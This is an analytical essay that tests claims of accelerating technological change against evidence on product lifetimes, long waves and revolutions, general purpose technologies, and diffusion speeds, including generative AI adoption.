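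Grouping each pair as a single wave gives starting dates of about 1948, 1964, 1983 and 2004. The intervals are 16, 19 and 21 years, and no successor to streaming had taken hold 21 years after the last wave began. This grouping is also a choice, but it is hard to find one that makes the intervals between major formats shrink steadily.

Like vinyl, other old technologies can survive the arrival of a new one. *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James, 2021) found that a new technology often, but not always, disrupts the old one. Some customers use both, and the two can coexist for a long time. Researchers therefore can't use the launch of a new technology as the end date of the previous one, even though launches are much easier to date than endings.

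Performance data don't always show a clear end date either. *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, 2005) followed 14 technologies in four markets, including computer printers and monitors. Performance often stood still for long periods and then jumped, rather than following the S-curve that Sood and Tellis expected from earlier theories. Some rivals overtook each other more than once and others never did, although the same theories had led them to expect each new technology to overtake the older one once.

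A technology that has stopped improving may soon improve again, so it is risky to predict the end of a paradigm from a slowdown, as Kurzweil did with Moore's law. And if the performance curves of two technologies cross more than once, two researchers with the same data could choose different dates for the change of leader, one using the first crossing and the other the last.

The result for airliners is similar to that for computers. Jets took over from piston engines around 1960 and have led for more than 65 years, which is longer than piston engines led, even counting from 1913. In all three industries, the leading technology has already lasted longer than at least one of its predecessors. The three include the industry Kurzweil chose, though they aren't a random sample.

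### Are products replaced sooner?

Managers and journalists often say that product life cycles are getting shorter, but they usually mean individual products, not paradigms. This is a separate claim, since product models can change quickly within a long-lived paradigm.

In *An Analysis of Product Lifetimes in a Technologically Dynamic Industry*, Barry Bayus (1998) studied desktop computers introduced between 1974 and 1992. He found that the lifetimes of the underlying product technologies and of individual models did not become systematically shorter. One would expect to see shrinking lifetimes in this industry if anywhere, because the technology was improving rapidly and many firms were entering the market.

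Growth in the number of firms may explain why so many people believe that products are disappearing faster. Suppose ten firms each sell one computer model for three years before replacing it. Customers see about three new models a year. If there are a hundred firms, they see about 33, although each model still lasts three years.

Bayus's data end in 1992, before most people had used the internet or a mobile phone. More recent measurements are of how long people keep a product before replacing it, which is a related but different quantity.

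In Britain, the average time before a mobile phone was replaced rose slightly from 2000 to 2002, then fell between 2003 and 2006 as phones gained cameras and music players. It was steady in 2007 and 2008 and then lengthened every year through 2016, the last year of data. Apple had introduced the iPhone in 2007, and after other firms adopted similar designs, many customers saw little reason to buy each new model. A study of only 2003 to 2006 would have found clear evidence that replacement was accelerating.

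Different measures of lifetime can move in opposite directions, as they did for cars. In Britain, manufacturers brought out new or heavily revised models about every seven years in the early 1970s and every five years in the 1990s. Yet cars were lasting longer. Their average age rose by about 30% between the 1960s and 1991, and it kept rising in many countries in the 2000s. Repair costs may have affected how long people kept their cars more than the pace of new designs did, since cheaper maintenance makes it worthwhile to keep an old car.

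In the mid-1960s, the interval between models was under four years, shorter than in the 1990s. Model cycles therefore appear to speed up in a chart that starts in 1970 but slow down in one that starts in 1965.

Wheat has a product cycle because breeders sell new varieties as pests and diseases overcome the old ones. The time that varieties resisted disease fell considerably between 1960 and 1973, then stayed fairly stable until at least 1995, even though breeders kept introducing new varieties every year. Farmers replaced a variety after about six years on average.

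## Do economy-wide technological revolutions come closer together?

In Carlota Perez's theory, each techno-economic paradigm grows out of a technological revolution and transforms most of an economy. *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) defines such a revolution as a "strongly interrelated constellation of technical innovations", so even an important invention doesn't qualify on its own. A revolution usually includes a cheap input such as coal, oil or microchips, a set of new products and processes, and a new infrastructure that makes transport or communication faster and cheaper.

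Historians' lists of economy-wide technological revolutions since the eighteenth century contain only two to six entries, so each list gives at most five intervals to compare.

### Long waves

The idea that revolutions arrive on a regular schedule comes from research on business cycles. In 1925 the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev argued from statistics on prices and growth that capitalist economies go through cycles of 40 to 60 years. *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022), a survey of this literature, describes several forerunners, including William Beveridge, who found a 54-year cycle in wheat prices.

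The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter named the cycles Kondratiev waves and attributed them to technology. He thought major innovations set off decades of growth, which slowed as the opportunities ran out. He dated the starts of three waves to 1787, 1843 and 1898, which are 56 and 55 years apart. If waves this regular exist and technological revolutions drive them, the revolutions are not coming closer together.

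Economists still disagree about whether the waves exist. Simon Kuznets objected in 1940 that Schumpeter had proved neither the 50-year cycle nor the clustering of great innovations. In the 1970s Gerhard Mensch argued that innovations bunch together in recessions, but Coccia reports that research by Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete did not support this. Perez and Murray Leach hoped to analyse the data from earlier studies together, but gave up because the data were so scant and economic historians drew conflicting conclusions from them, even for single industries.

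Patents give conflicting results too. Korotayev and two colleagues suggested that the number of patents granted worldwide per million people followed Kondratiev waves between 1900 and 2008. But *Knowledge-generating Efficiency in Innovation Systems* (Ivanova and Leydesdorff, 2015) plotted US patents from 1840 to 2013 and found that the waves other scholars date to 1848–1895 and 1895–1940 merged into one.

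The 250 years since the Industrial Revolution have room for only about five cycles, which is very little data for a statistical test. The usual methods can also create waves that aren't there. Kondratiev removed the long-run trend from his figures and smoothed them with nine-year averages. In 1927 his colleague Eugen Slutsky showed that averaging random numbers can produce convincing cycles. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen thinks technology advances continuously and tends to accelerate, with ups and downs that only look periodic.

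Perez dates technological revolutions by when their technologies appeared and no longer relies on upswings and downswings in output. We can therefore check her list for shrinking intervals between revolutions, whether or not the waves in output are real.

### Perez's five revolutions

| Revolution | Start | What happened that year | Interval to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771 | Richard Arkwright's water-powered cotton mill | 58 years |
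| Steam and railways | 1829 | George and Robert Stephenson's locomotive *Rocket* | 46 years |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875 | Andrew Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh | 33 years |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | Ford's Model T | 63 years |
| Information and telecommunications | 1971 | Intel's first microprocessor | not yet agreed |

The four complete intervals average 50 years. They shrink from 58 years to 46 to 33, then jump to 63, the longest. Someone with this list in 1908 would have had good reason to think revolutions were coming closer together, because each interval had been about 12 years shorter than the one before. If that trend had continued, the next revolution would have begun by about 1929, but it began in 1971.

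One simple way to look for a trend is to compare each interval with every later one. The four intervals make six pairs. The later interval is shorter in three pairs (58 and 46, 58 and 33, 46 and 33) and longer in the other three (58 and 63, 46 and 63, 33 and 63). An even split is the most common result when numbers are in random order, so the list shows no trend in either direction.

Four intervals are too few to detect a slow decline of, say, 10% a century, but enough to count against a fast one. In Modis's newer list of milestones, intervals halved about every 140 years. If the intervals between technological revolutions had shrunk at that pace, starting from the 58-year interval that began in 1771, the one that began in 1908 would have lasted about 29 years, less than half its actual length.

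The result is sensitive to small changes in the dates. In her 2024 essay, Perez starts the age of mass production with Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913 instead of the Model T in 1908. The intervals are then 58, 46, 38 and 58 years. Among the six possible pairs of intervals, the later one is shorter in three, longer in two and equal in one.

### Is AI the start of a sixth revolution?

The next interval in Perez's list depends on whether AI counts as a new revolution. She counts it as part of the information revolution, because it depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors. She compares AI to plastics, which spread into nearly every industry from the 1930s but belonged to the age of oil and mass production. She also places electricity in the age of steel, because electrical equipment and long-distance cables needed cheap steel.

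Others think AI is a separate revolution. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, suggests that AI may be as transformative as steam, electricity and computing. AI could be a separate revolution even though it depends on computers, because revolutions normally build on earlier ones. Perez herself says that the age of steel relied heavily on the steam engine. Her stronger argument against counting AI separately is that a revolution needs a new constellation of technologies, and AI still uses the chips and networks of the current one.

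| Treatment of AI | Latest interval | Falling pairs | Rising pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | none | 3 | 3 |
| Sixth revolution, from deep learning in 2012 | 41 years | 6 | 4 |
| Sixth revolution, from ChatGPT in 2022 | 51 years | 5 | 5 |
| Part of the information revolution | at least 55 years | 3 | 5, with 2 undecided |

The evidence for shortening is strongest if a separate AI revolution is dated to 2012. The later interval between revolutions is then shorter than the earlier one in six of the ten possible pairs, but five intervals in random order would produce at least six such pairs 41% of the time. If AI is instead part of the information revolution, the later interval is longer in most of the pairs that can already be compared.

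Perez also allows for a third possibility, that AI is an early sign of the next revolution. Steel improved railways in the 1860s before it became the basis of a new age, and computers existed for two decades before the microprocessor. She imagines a sixth revolution that combines AI with biotechnology and new materials. That revolution would start later than AI did, which would make the interval since 1971 even longer.

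By Perez's start dates, the information revolution has run for 55 years so far, compared with 63 for the age of mass production, although she writes that it "has lasted much longer than previous ones". It has, however, taken longer to reach what she calls a "golden age". In her theory, a revolution begins with decades of financial speculation and upheaval, reaches a turning point, and then brings this period of broadly shared growth. Mass production reached its golden age in 1945, 37 years after the Model T, but the information revolution still hadn't reached its own by 2024, 53 years after the microprocessor.

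### Lists in which the intervals do shrink

In *The waves of the technological innovations of the modern age*, Daniel Šmihula (2009) argues that each wave of technological innovation is shorter than the last because technological progress is accelerating. He found it strange that most economists insisted on waves of equal length. He dates the starts of five waves to 1600, 1780, 1880, 1940 and 1985, which gives intervals of 180, 100, 60 and 45 years, and he expected the next to be about 30.

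Two of Šmihula's choices contribute a good deal to this pattern. He begins with a "financial-agricultural revolution" in the Netherlands and England, which includes joint-stock companies, crop rotation and the potato. This adds a 180-year interval at the start, and most other lists have nothing comparable. He also treats water-powered factories and railways as one wave lasting a century, whereas Freeman, whose list he quotes, starts a separate steam-powered wave in 1848. Adding that date to Šmihula's list makes the intervals 180, 68, 32, 60 and 45 years, so they no longer shrink every time.

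Freeman's dates are better evidence for shortening. In a 2001 book with Francisco Louçã, he dated the starts of the five revolutions to 1780, 1848, 1895, 1941 and 1973, which gives intervals of 68, 47, 46 and 32 years. Freeman worked with Perez for years, and their lists describe roughly the same revolutions, but only his intervals shrink throughout.

The two lists differ because Freeman starts most of his waves later. Perez begins a revolution when its technologies first appear, whereas scholars of long waves usually begin with the economic upswing that follows. Freeman's first four dates are 9, 19, 20 and 33 years after hers, but his date for computers, 1973, is only two years after hers and marks the start of a slump rather than an upswing. If he had started the computer wave 20 years after Perez, the average gap for his other waves, his last interval would be 50 years instead of 32. Šmihula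 also thinks Freeman dated computers too early.

Even on Freeman's dates, the intervals between revolutions have probably stopped shrinking. The next interval would be shorter than 32 years only if a new revolution began before 2005. Recent AI came too late for that, so the trend continues only if something else, such as the spread of the internet in the 1990s, counts as a new revolution.

Many popular accounts say that technological revolutions are coming closer together. The World Economic Forum's *Waves of change* (2021) lists six waves, beginning in about 1785, 1845, 1900, 1950, 1990 and 2020, and says that their length continues to shrink. *Long Wave Cycles of Innovation*, a page on a transport geography website, gives 60 years for the first wave and 40 for the fourth. It attributes the fall to organized research and the faster spread of its results. But the recent intervals in the World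 Economic Forum's list are short because it gives the internet its own wave and starts the next one only a year before the article appeared. Choosing events so close to the present tends to make intervals look shorter.

The table compares these lists with several others that Perez and Murray Leach collected, by the economists Robert Gordon and Andrew Tylecote and by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum.

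| List | Starting dates | Intervals in years |
|---|---|---|
| Perez | 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908, 1971 | 58, 46, 33, 63 |
| Schumpeter | 1787, 1843, 1898 | 56, 55 |
| Tylecote | 1780, 1850, 1896, 1945 | 70, 46, 49 |
| Gordon | 1750, 1870, 1972 | 120, 102 |
| Schwab | 1784, 1870, 1969 | 86, 99 |
| Freeman | 1780, 1848, 1895, 1941, 1973 | 68, 47, 46, 32 |
| Šmihula | 1600, 1780, 1880, 1940, 1985 | 180, 100, 60, 45 |
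| World Economic Forum | 1785, 1845, 1900, 1950, 1990, 2020 | 60, 55, 50, 40, 30 |

Schwab's list leaves out his "fourth industrial revolution" because he gave it no starting date. If it began by 2016, when he published his book about it, his last interval would be at most 47 years.

In none of the lists do intervals shorten nearly as fast as Kurzweil's halving every decade. From the first interval to the last, their length halved about every 150 years in Freeman's list, every 170 in Šmihula's and every 205 in the World Economic Forum's.

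### How surprising is a list that shrinks every time?

Four intervals of different lengths can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and only one runs from longest to shortest. So if interval lengths had no trend, four intervals would still appear in that order about 4% of the time. The chance is one in six for three intervals and one in two for two.

By this test, Freeman's and Šmihula's lists would each be fairly strong evidence if they were the only ones. But there are many lists, and people who believe in acceleration naturally quote the ones that show it. If ten scholars independently drew up lists of four intervals with no trend, there would be a 35% chance that in at least one list every interval was shorter than the one before. The exact figure doesn't apply to real lists, which aren't independent because scholars read each other's work. Even so, chance could easily produce such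 a list.

If the World Economic Forum's five intervals were put in random order, the chance that each would be shorter than the one before is 1 in 120. This calculation assumes that whoever chose the dates didn't have the pattern in mind, but such round dates suggest that they were chosen for illustration rather than measured.

A forecast is a better test than another list because its dates are fixed in advance. Šmihula predicted in 2009 that a "biomedical-hydrogen revolution" would begin between 2015 and 2020 and that its wave would end around 2035. He expected hydrogen to gradually replace petrol. He also expected the largest profits and most revolutionary ideas to come from outside information technology.

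He was wrong about the technologies. Gene editing and messenger RNA vaccines were important advances, but batteries did far more than hydrogen to replace petrol, and the most profitable new technology of the period was AI. His timing looks better if AI counts as a new revolution. The computer wave, which began in 1985, would then have ended with deep learning in 2012, after 27 years, close to the 30 he expected. If AI is part of the computer wave, that wave has already lasted 41 years. It would break his pattern if it continued beyond 2030, because it would then be longer than the wave before it.

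### A forecast from patents

Ivanova and Leydesdorff based their forecasts on patent counts instead of a list of revolutions. They divided their series of US patents per million inhabitants into four periods and fitted a straight line to each. Each line is steeper than the one before.

| Period | Length | Yearly increase in patents granted per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–1945 | 105 years | 2.9 |
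| 1945–1980 | 35 years | 3.7 |
| 1980–2006 | about 25 years | 12.2 |
| From 2006 | still running in 2013 | 74.1 |

Ivanova and Leydesdorff interpret each period as a different "knowledge-generating paradigm". Before 1945, most inventions came from single institutions. Then universities and companies began to work together, and from about 1980 governments joined them in three-way networks. These paradigms are ways of organizing research, not technologies, but Ivanova and Leydesdorff expect them to produce technologies with ever shorter lives.

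To forecast the next changes, they used the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Further along the series, each number is about 1.618 times the last. Dividing 105 years by this ratio $k$ times gives

$$L_k = \frac{105}{1.618^{\,k}}$$

For $k$ = 2, 3, 4 and 5, the lengths are about 40, 25, 15 and 9.5 years. The first two roughly match the observed 35 and 25 years. Ivanova and Leydesdorff therefore expected the paradigm that began in 2006 to last 15 years, until 2021, and the following one to end around 2030.

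The fit is weaker than it looks. It has to skip $k$ = 1, which would give a period of 65 years that doesn't appear in the data. The starting length of 105 years is also partly an accident, because the data begin in 1840, which wasn't the start of a paradigm. Counting from 1790, when the United States began granting patents under federal law, would make the first period 155 years long and move the forecast from 2021 to about 2029.

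Each predicted length is 62% of the one before, so the shortening is hyperbolic, and the series runs out in about 2046.

We can judge the 2021 forecast by the measure Ivanova and Leydesdorff used. A new paradigm should appear as a steeper line, with patents per million people rising by more than 74 each year. At the present US population, the patent office would have to grant about 25,000 more patents each year than the year before. Examining an application usually takes two years or more, so the fairest test uses several years of patents granted from about 2024 onwards.

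Early evidence weighs against the forecast. Annual US patent grants peaked in 2019 and then fell for four straight years, so the rapid rise that began in 2006 ended well before a steeper one could replace it. Counting the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022 as the predicted change would mean switching measures after the fact. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of invention, since they depend on the law and the number of patent examiners.

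### Counting general purpose technologies

Economists also study individual technologies that spread through the whole economy, which they call general purpose technologies. In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them, from crop farming to nanotechnology.

| Period | Technologies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 9000 BC to AD 1400 | Crops, livestock, smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron, the water wheel | 8 |
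| 15th century | Three-masted sailing ship | 1 |
| 16th century | Printing | 1 |
| 17th century | None | 0 |
| 18th century | Steam engine, factory system | 2 |
| 19th century | Railways, iron steamships, internal combustion engine, electricity | 4 |
| 20th century | Cars, aeroplanes, mass production, computers, lean production, the internet, biotechnology | 7 |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology | 1 |

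The list shows a clear acceleration, from one technology every 1,300 years before 1400 to one every 14 years in the twentieth century. Since the eighteenth century, the number per century has nearly doubled from one century to the next.

It's doubtful whether the entries are comparable. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, later set out six criteria for a general purpose technology, including that it starts out crude, has many applications, makes a wide range of other inventions possible and has no close substitute. They acknowledge that the difference from other technologies is a matter of degree. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, asked why the wheel and the engine qualified but the pulley, the lever and the ball-bearing did not. He also doubted whether "factory production" was specific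 enough to count as a technique.

The newest entries are a further problem because the book came out before anyone could know how important they would become. Bekar and colleagues say it was clear early on that biotechnology and nanotechnology had the potential to become general purpose technologies. But they add that potential isn't enough, citing hydrogen fuel cells as a technology that had it but never became efficient enough to spread. A list made in 1800 that counted technologies by their potential might also have included some that never became general purpose technologies, such as hot-air balloons.

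Many of the recent entries are also offshoots of others on the list. Railways and steamships used steam engines, cars and aeroplanes used internal combustion engines, and the internet connects computers. Mass production and lean production (a Japanese method of manufacturing with little stock and little waste) are both ways to run a factory. If each group of related technologies is counted once, at the date of its first member, the rate stays at two per century: steam and the factory in the eighteenth, internal combustion and electricity in the nineteenth, and computers and biotechnology in the twentieth.

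This grouping is also open to argument, since railways changed society in ways that stationary steam engines never did. But Bekar and colleagues report that some scholars go further and accept only two or three general purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, namely steam, electricity and, less certainly, computing. On that view, general purpose technologies arrive roughly a century apart.

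Too little of this century has passed to decide between these readings. At the twentieth century's rate of seven per hundred years, about two new technologies should have appeared by 2026, and at twice that rate between three and four. There have been two if nanotechnology and AI both count.

Like the milestone charts, the full list doesn't show how long technologies last, because most of its entries are still in use. Bekar and colleagues chose a broad definition partly to study how general purpose technologies interact when they overlap.

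### Do they pay off sooner?

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts studied how long such technologies take to raise productivity. He estimated how much economic growth came from a particular technology using growth accounting, which splits growth into the parts due to more labour, more capital and greater efficiency.

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's improved engine of 1769. Steam reached its potential only with high-pressure engines after 1850. Kishtainy explains that the industries using steam were at first too small to make much difference to the economy, and that firms had to move their workers into factories to get the full benefit.

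Electricity took less time. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, and American manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, call the roughly three decades before the surge a "productivity pause". Computers took even less time. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the microprocessor. Crafts, in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, found that computing's contribution was already fairly large before then. He thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from computers sooner.

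The delays were roughly 100 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 25 for computers. This is better evidence of acceleration than most of the lists, because Crafts used similar methods for all three technologies. But three delays in random order would have a one-in-six chance of shrinking each time, and the dates are again open to choice. Counting from the first commercial computers in 1951 instead of the microprocessor gives a delay of about 44 years, no shorter than electricity's. The steam figure is also for Britain, while the other two are for the United States.

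Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concludes only that the delay before steam and electricity brought benefits was substantial. According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, he thought it "quite plausible" that AI's benefits would also take time to arrive, because firms must reorganize and make other investments before they benefit fully.

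A technology that raises productivity sooner doesn't necessarily stay dominant for less time. Computers raised productivity much faster than steam did, but by Perez's dates the information revolution has already lasted nine years longer than the age of steam and railways.

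## Do new technologies spread faster, and does that shorten lifetimes?

Kurzweil told Kevin Drum that, of his charts, the one people could validly extend into the future was "Mass Use of Inventions", which shows how many years each invention took to reach a quarter of the US population. Kurzweil (2006) gives about half a century for the telephone and seven years for the Web. He presents this as evidence that the paradigm-shift rate is accelerating, and says that rate covers how fast we both introduce and adopt new ways of doing things.

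Even by Kurzweil's numbers, adoption times shrank much more slowly than his claim about paradigm shifts would suggest. The time a technology took to reach a quarter of Americans fell from 50 years for the telephone, which dates from 1876, to 7 years for the Web, which dates from 1991. That means adoption time halved about every 40 years. If it had halved every decade, the Web would have reached a quarter of Americans in less than a week.

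The numbers also depend on the start date. About a quarter of Americans were using the internet by 1998. The trade association CCIA (2025) dates the Web from its public release in April 1993, around when the first popular browser appeared, while *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2024) starts in 1995, when the US government's research network closed and the internet opened fully to commercial traffic.

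| Start date | Event | Years to reach a quarter of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | ARPANET begins running | about 29 |
| 1991 | First websites open to outsiders | 7 |
| 1993 | Public release of the Web | 5 |
| 1995 | Internet opens fully to commercial traffic | 3 |

The first date is too early for a fair comparison, because the public could not use ARPANET, whereas companies were selling telephone service by 1877. The other three dates are reasonable, but the longest adoption time they give is more than twice the shortest.

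How long the telephone took to reach 25% adoption in the United States depends on whether one counts households with a telephone or telephones per person. About 35% of American households had one in 1920, so household adoption passed 25% within 44 years of Alexander Graham Bell's patent. But the country had only about 12 telephones for every hundred people in 1920, and did not reach 25 until the late 1940s, more than 70 years after the patent.

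The choice of products also affects the apparent trend. Television reached a quarter of American households about ten years after commercial broadcasts began in 1941. The microwave oven went on sale for home use in 1955 and took about 30 years to reach the same share. A chart with just these two products would show adoption slowing down. Sood and Van den Bulte (2016) note in *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?* that three earlier studies used three different launch dates for the microwave, up to 11 years apart.

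Censoring also biases a chart like Kurzweil's towards fast recent technologies. Such a chart drawn in 2005 can include a product launched in 1990 only if the product reached a quarter of the population within 15 years.

### Household products

The marketing researcher Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, tried to avoid these problems. He followed 31 electrical household products in the United States from 1923 to 1996, and dated each from the year it reached 5% of households instead of from its launch. He then fitted a logistic curve to each product's spread. On such a curve, the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling depends only on the growth rate $r$:

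$$\text{time from 10\% to 90\%} = \frac{\ln 81}{r} \approx \frac{4.4}{r}$$

At the average growth rate in his data, 0.48, this takes about nine years. The estimated time fell from 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 to 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980, so it halved in 34 years. If it had halved every decade, it would have fallen to 1.3 years by 1980.

Van den Bulte could explain nearly all the differences in speed by purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the kinds of product on sale. Products that had several competing standards early on, such as personal computers and video recorders, spread unusually fast once they had reached 5% of households, and they appear only late in his data. After he allowed for these factors, no trend over time remained.

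So the acceleration was real, but it came largely from richer households and a different mix of products. It would probably have weakened if incomes had stopped growing. (Purchasing power rose fairly steadily over the period, though, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of anything else that rose steadily.)

Other evidence fits this explanation. Sood and Van den Bulte found that rising incomes speed up the spread of electronics and telephones, but not of "white goods" such as freezers and dishwashers. If income drives the acceleration, we would expect no acceleration among home appliances. Among home appliances alone, the year of introduction indeed had no statistical relationship with how fast a product spread.

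Their study covers 15 products in 86 countries between 1977 and 2010, and measures the time from 1% of households to 10% and to 50%. It includes cases that had not yet reached the target, which matters a lot in poorer countries. In India, for example, none of the products went from 1% to 50% during the period. The study also uses actual shares of households, so it doesn't need to estimate a ceiling on adoption. When a product is still spreading, fitting a logistic curve tends to underestimate the ceiling, which makes adoption look nearly complete and therefore fast. Recent products have the shortest records, so this error can make adoption seem to be accelerating when it isn't.

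Sood and Van den Bulte conclude that products did spread faster over time, especially on the way to 50% adoption, but the acceleration on the way to 10% disappeared once they allowed for how long each product had been spreading. Products tend to spread slowly at first and then faster, so adoption seems to accelerate if the later years of a study contain more products that are past their slow start. They also reviewed earlier research and found "no compelling evidence yet of broad diffusion acceleration".

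The clearest acceleration is in the time between a product's launch and its takeoff, before any of these measurements begin. Sales of a new product often stay low for years and then suddenly rise. Across 39 generations of technology in 12 markets, including televisions, games consoles and steel making, the wait for takeoff averaged 17 years for technologies launched before 1940, 3.7 years for those launched between 1940 and 1980, and 1.6 years for those launched after that.

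Falling prices may be part of the reason. The price of a video recorder rose from about $600 in 1972 to $714 in 1976, and sales took off only when the price fell in 1977. Manufacturers with long experience of video recorders made the DVD player, and its price halved within two years of its 1997 launch.

Within a market, later generations also took off sooner than earlier ones. The average time to takeoff fell from 7.3 years for the first generation to 5.6 for the second and 2.9 for the third. But this seems to be because later generations launched later in history, since generation makes no significant difference once launch year is taken into account. After takeoff, later generations spread no faster than earlier ones, except in steelmaking.

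### Arrival in different countries

Economists have found that, over a longer period, technologies have been reaching each country sooner after their invention. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a technology arrived 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn had no direct record of most arrival dates, so they inferred them from how use of each technology grew in each country. Growth is steep soon after a technology arrives and then flattens. A country where use is still climbing steeply after it has flattened elsewhere probably got the technology later. For steam and motor ships, this method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

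In an earlier draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) calculate that technologies invented a decade later had lags 4.3 years shorter on average. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers.

However, part of the recent fall in lags may come from censoring. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, and they included a country only if it had more than ten years of data on a technology. Economists in this field date the internet from 1983, so countries that started using it after about 1993 had too little data to be included, and the measured lags could hardly exceed ten years. For cars, dated from 1885, they could measure lags of up to a century. The limit matters much less for older technologies, and lags also shrank among those, so censoring can't explain the whole trend.

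*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), by World Intellectual Property Organization economists Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Some of its average lags are below.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 years |
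| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The lag has generally shortened, but solar power took longer to arrive than the telephone. The figure for electric cars understates the lag because it counts from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Counting from the 1890s, when manufacturers were already selling electric cars, would make the lag more than a century.

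Across all 31 technologies, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, halving every 62 years. In advanced economies it halves about every 100 years. For technologies invented after 1990 it halves every 12 years, close to Kurzweil's figure, but this group consists only of 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. Each could reuse much of the previous one's equipment and customer base. The data also record how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

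The trend must eventually weaken because a lag can't fall below zero. If lags kept falling from the personal computer's 14 years at Comin and Hobijn's pace of 4.3 years per decade, they would reach zero for technologies invented in about 2006.

A technology that reaches a country sooner doesn't necessarily spread faster there. Sood and Van den Bulte point out that Comin and Hobijn's method assumes the same shape of curve in every country, so it can't detect differences in how quickly a technology spreads after it arrives. Evidence on that later spread is mixed. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use converged three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. But Fink and colleagues found that, among technologies invented before 1990, developing countries lagged further behind in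 how intensively they used newer technologies.

### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request, has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Bick and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024 and found that 39% used it. They copied the wording of their questions from a government survey that had asked about computers since 1984. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts the figure at 45%, and by August 2026 it had reached 60.8%, according to Harvard's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

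| Technology | Counting from | Early use | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 20% after 3 years | 70% after 22 years |
| Internet | Commercial traffic, 1995 | 20% after 2 years | 60% after 7 years |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 39–45% after 2 years | 61% after nearly 4 years |

Generative AI's early lead over the computer came mostly from use outside work. About 34% of people used generative AI outside their jobs after two years, while only 5% used a computer at home after three. Use at work was nearly equal in the original study, at 27% for generative AI and 25% for the computer. That gap has since widened, and the Harvard tracker's current estimate is that generative AI reached a level of workplace use similar to the computer's in a third of the time.

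Growth may already be slowing, as expected on an S-curve. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, reported that adoption had risen ten percentage points in a year, to 54.6%. By August 2026 it had risen only another six points.

Estimates of generative AI adoption depend on what counts as use. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, November 2026) reports that 75% of Americans have tried it at least once. A Pew survey found that 49% of adults use chatbots, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Even the lower figure is higher than the internet's at the same age, when about a third of Americans were online.

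*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers but only 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Many people use it lightly. The Harvard tracker estimates that workers spend 5.3% of their hours using generative AI, and *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes its adoption as "widespread but shallow". In many poorer countries, fewer than 10% of working-age adults use AI, compared with more than half in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

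Generative AI comes closer than any earlier technology to supporting a fast acceleration on Kurzweil's chart. Bick and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 27% of Americans under 65 had tried ChatGPT by February 2024, 15 months after its launch. With Kurzweil's figure of seven years for the Web, adoption time halved about every 13 years. The halving time rises to about 22 years if the internet took three years, counting from 1995.

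Much of the difference comes from cost. Early computer users had to buy expensive hardware, and internet users needed a modem and a subscription, but anyone already online could try ChatGPT for free. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, also attributes AI's fast adoption partly to its use of existing digital infrastructure. Generative AI could spread this quickly because computers, phones and the internet were already widespread and still in use.

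### From fast spread to short life

Faster adoption could shorten lifetimes because a successor that spreads faster can displace the incumbent sooner. A lifetime is the succession interval plus the successor's takeover time, and faster adoption shortens the takeover time. If a successor appears 20 years after the incumbent and needs another 14 to overtake it, the incumbent lasts 34 years. If the takeover time halves, as adoption times did in Van den Bulte's data, it falls to 7 years and the incumbent lasts 27.

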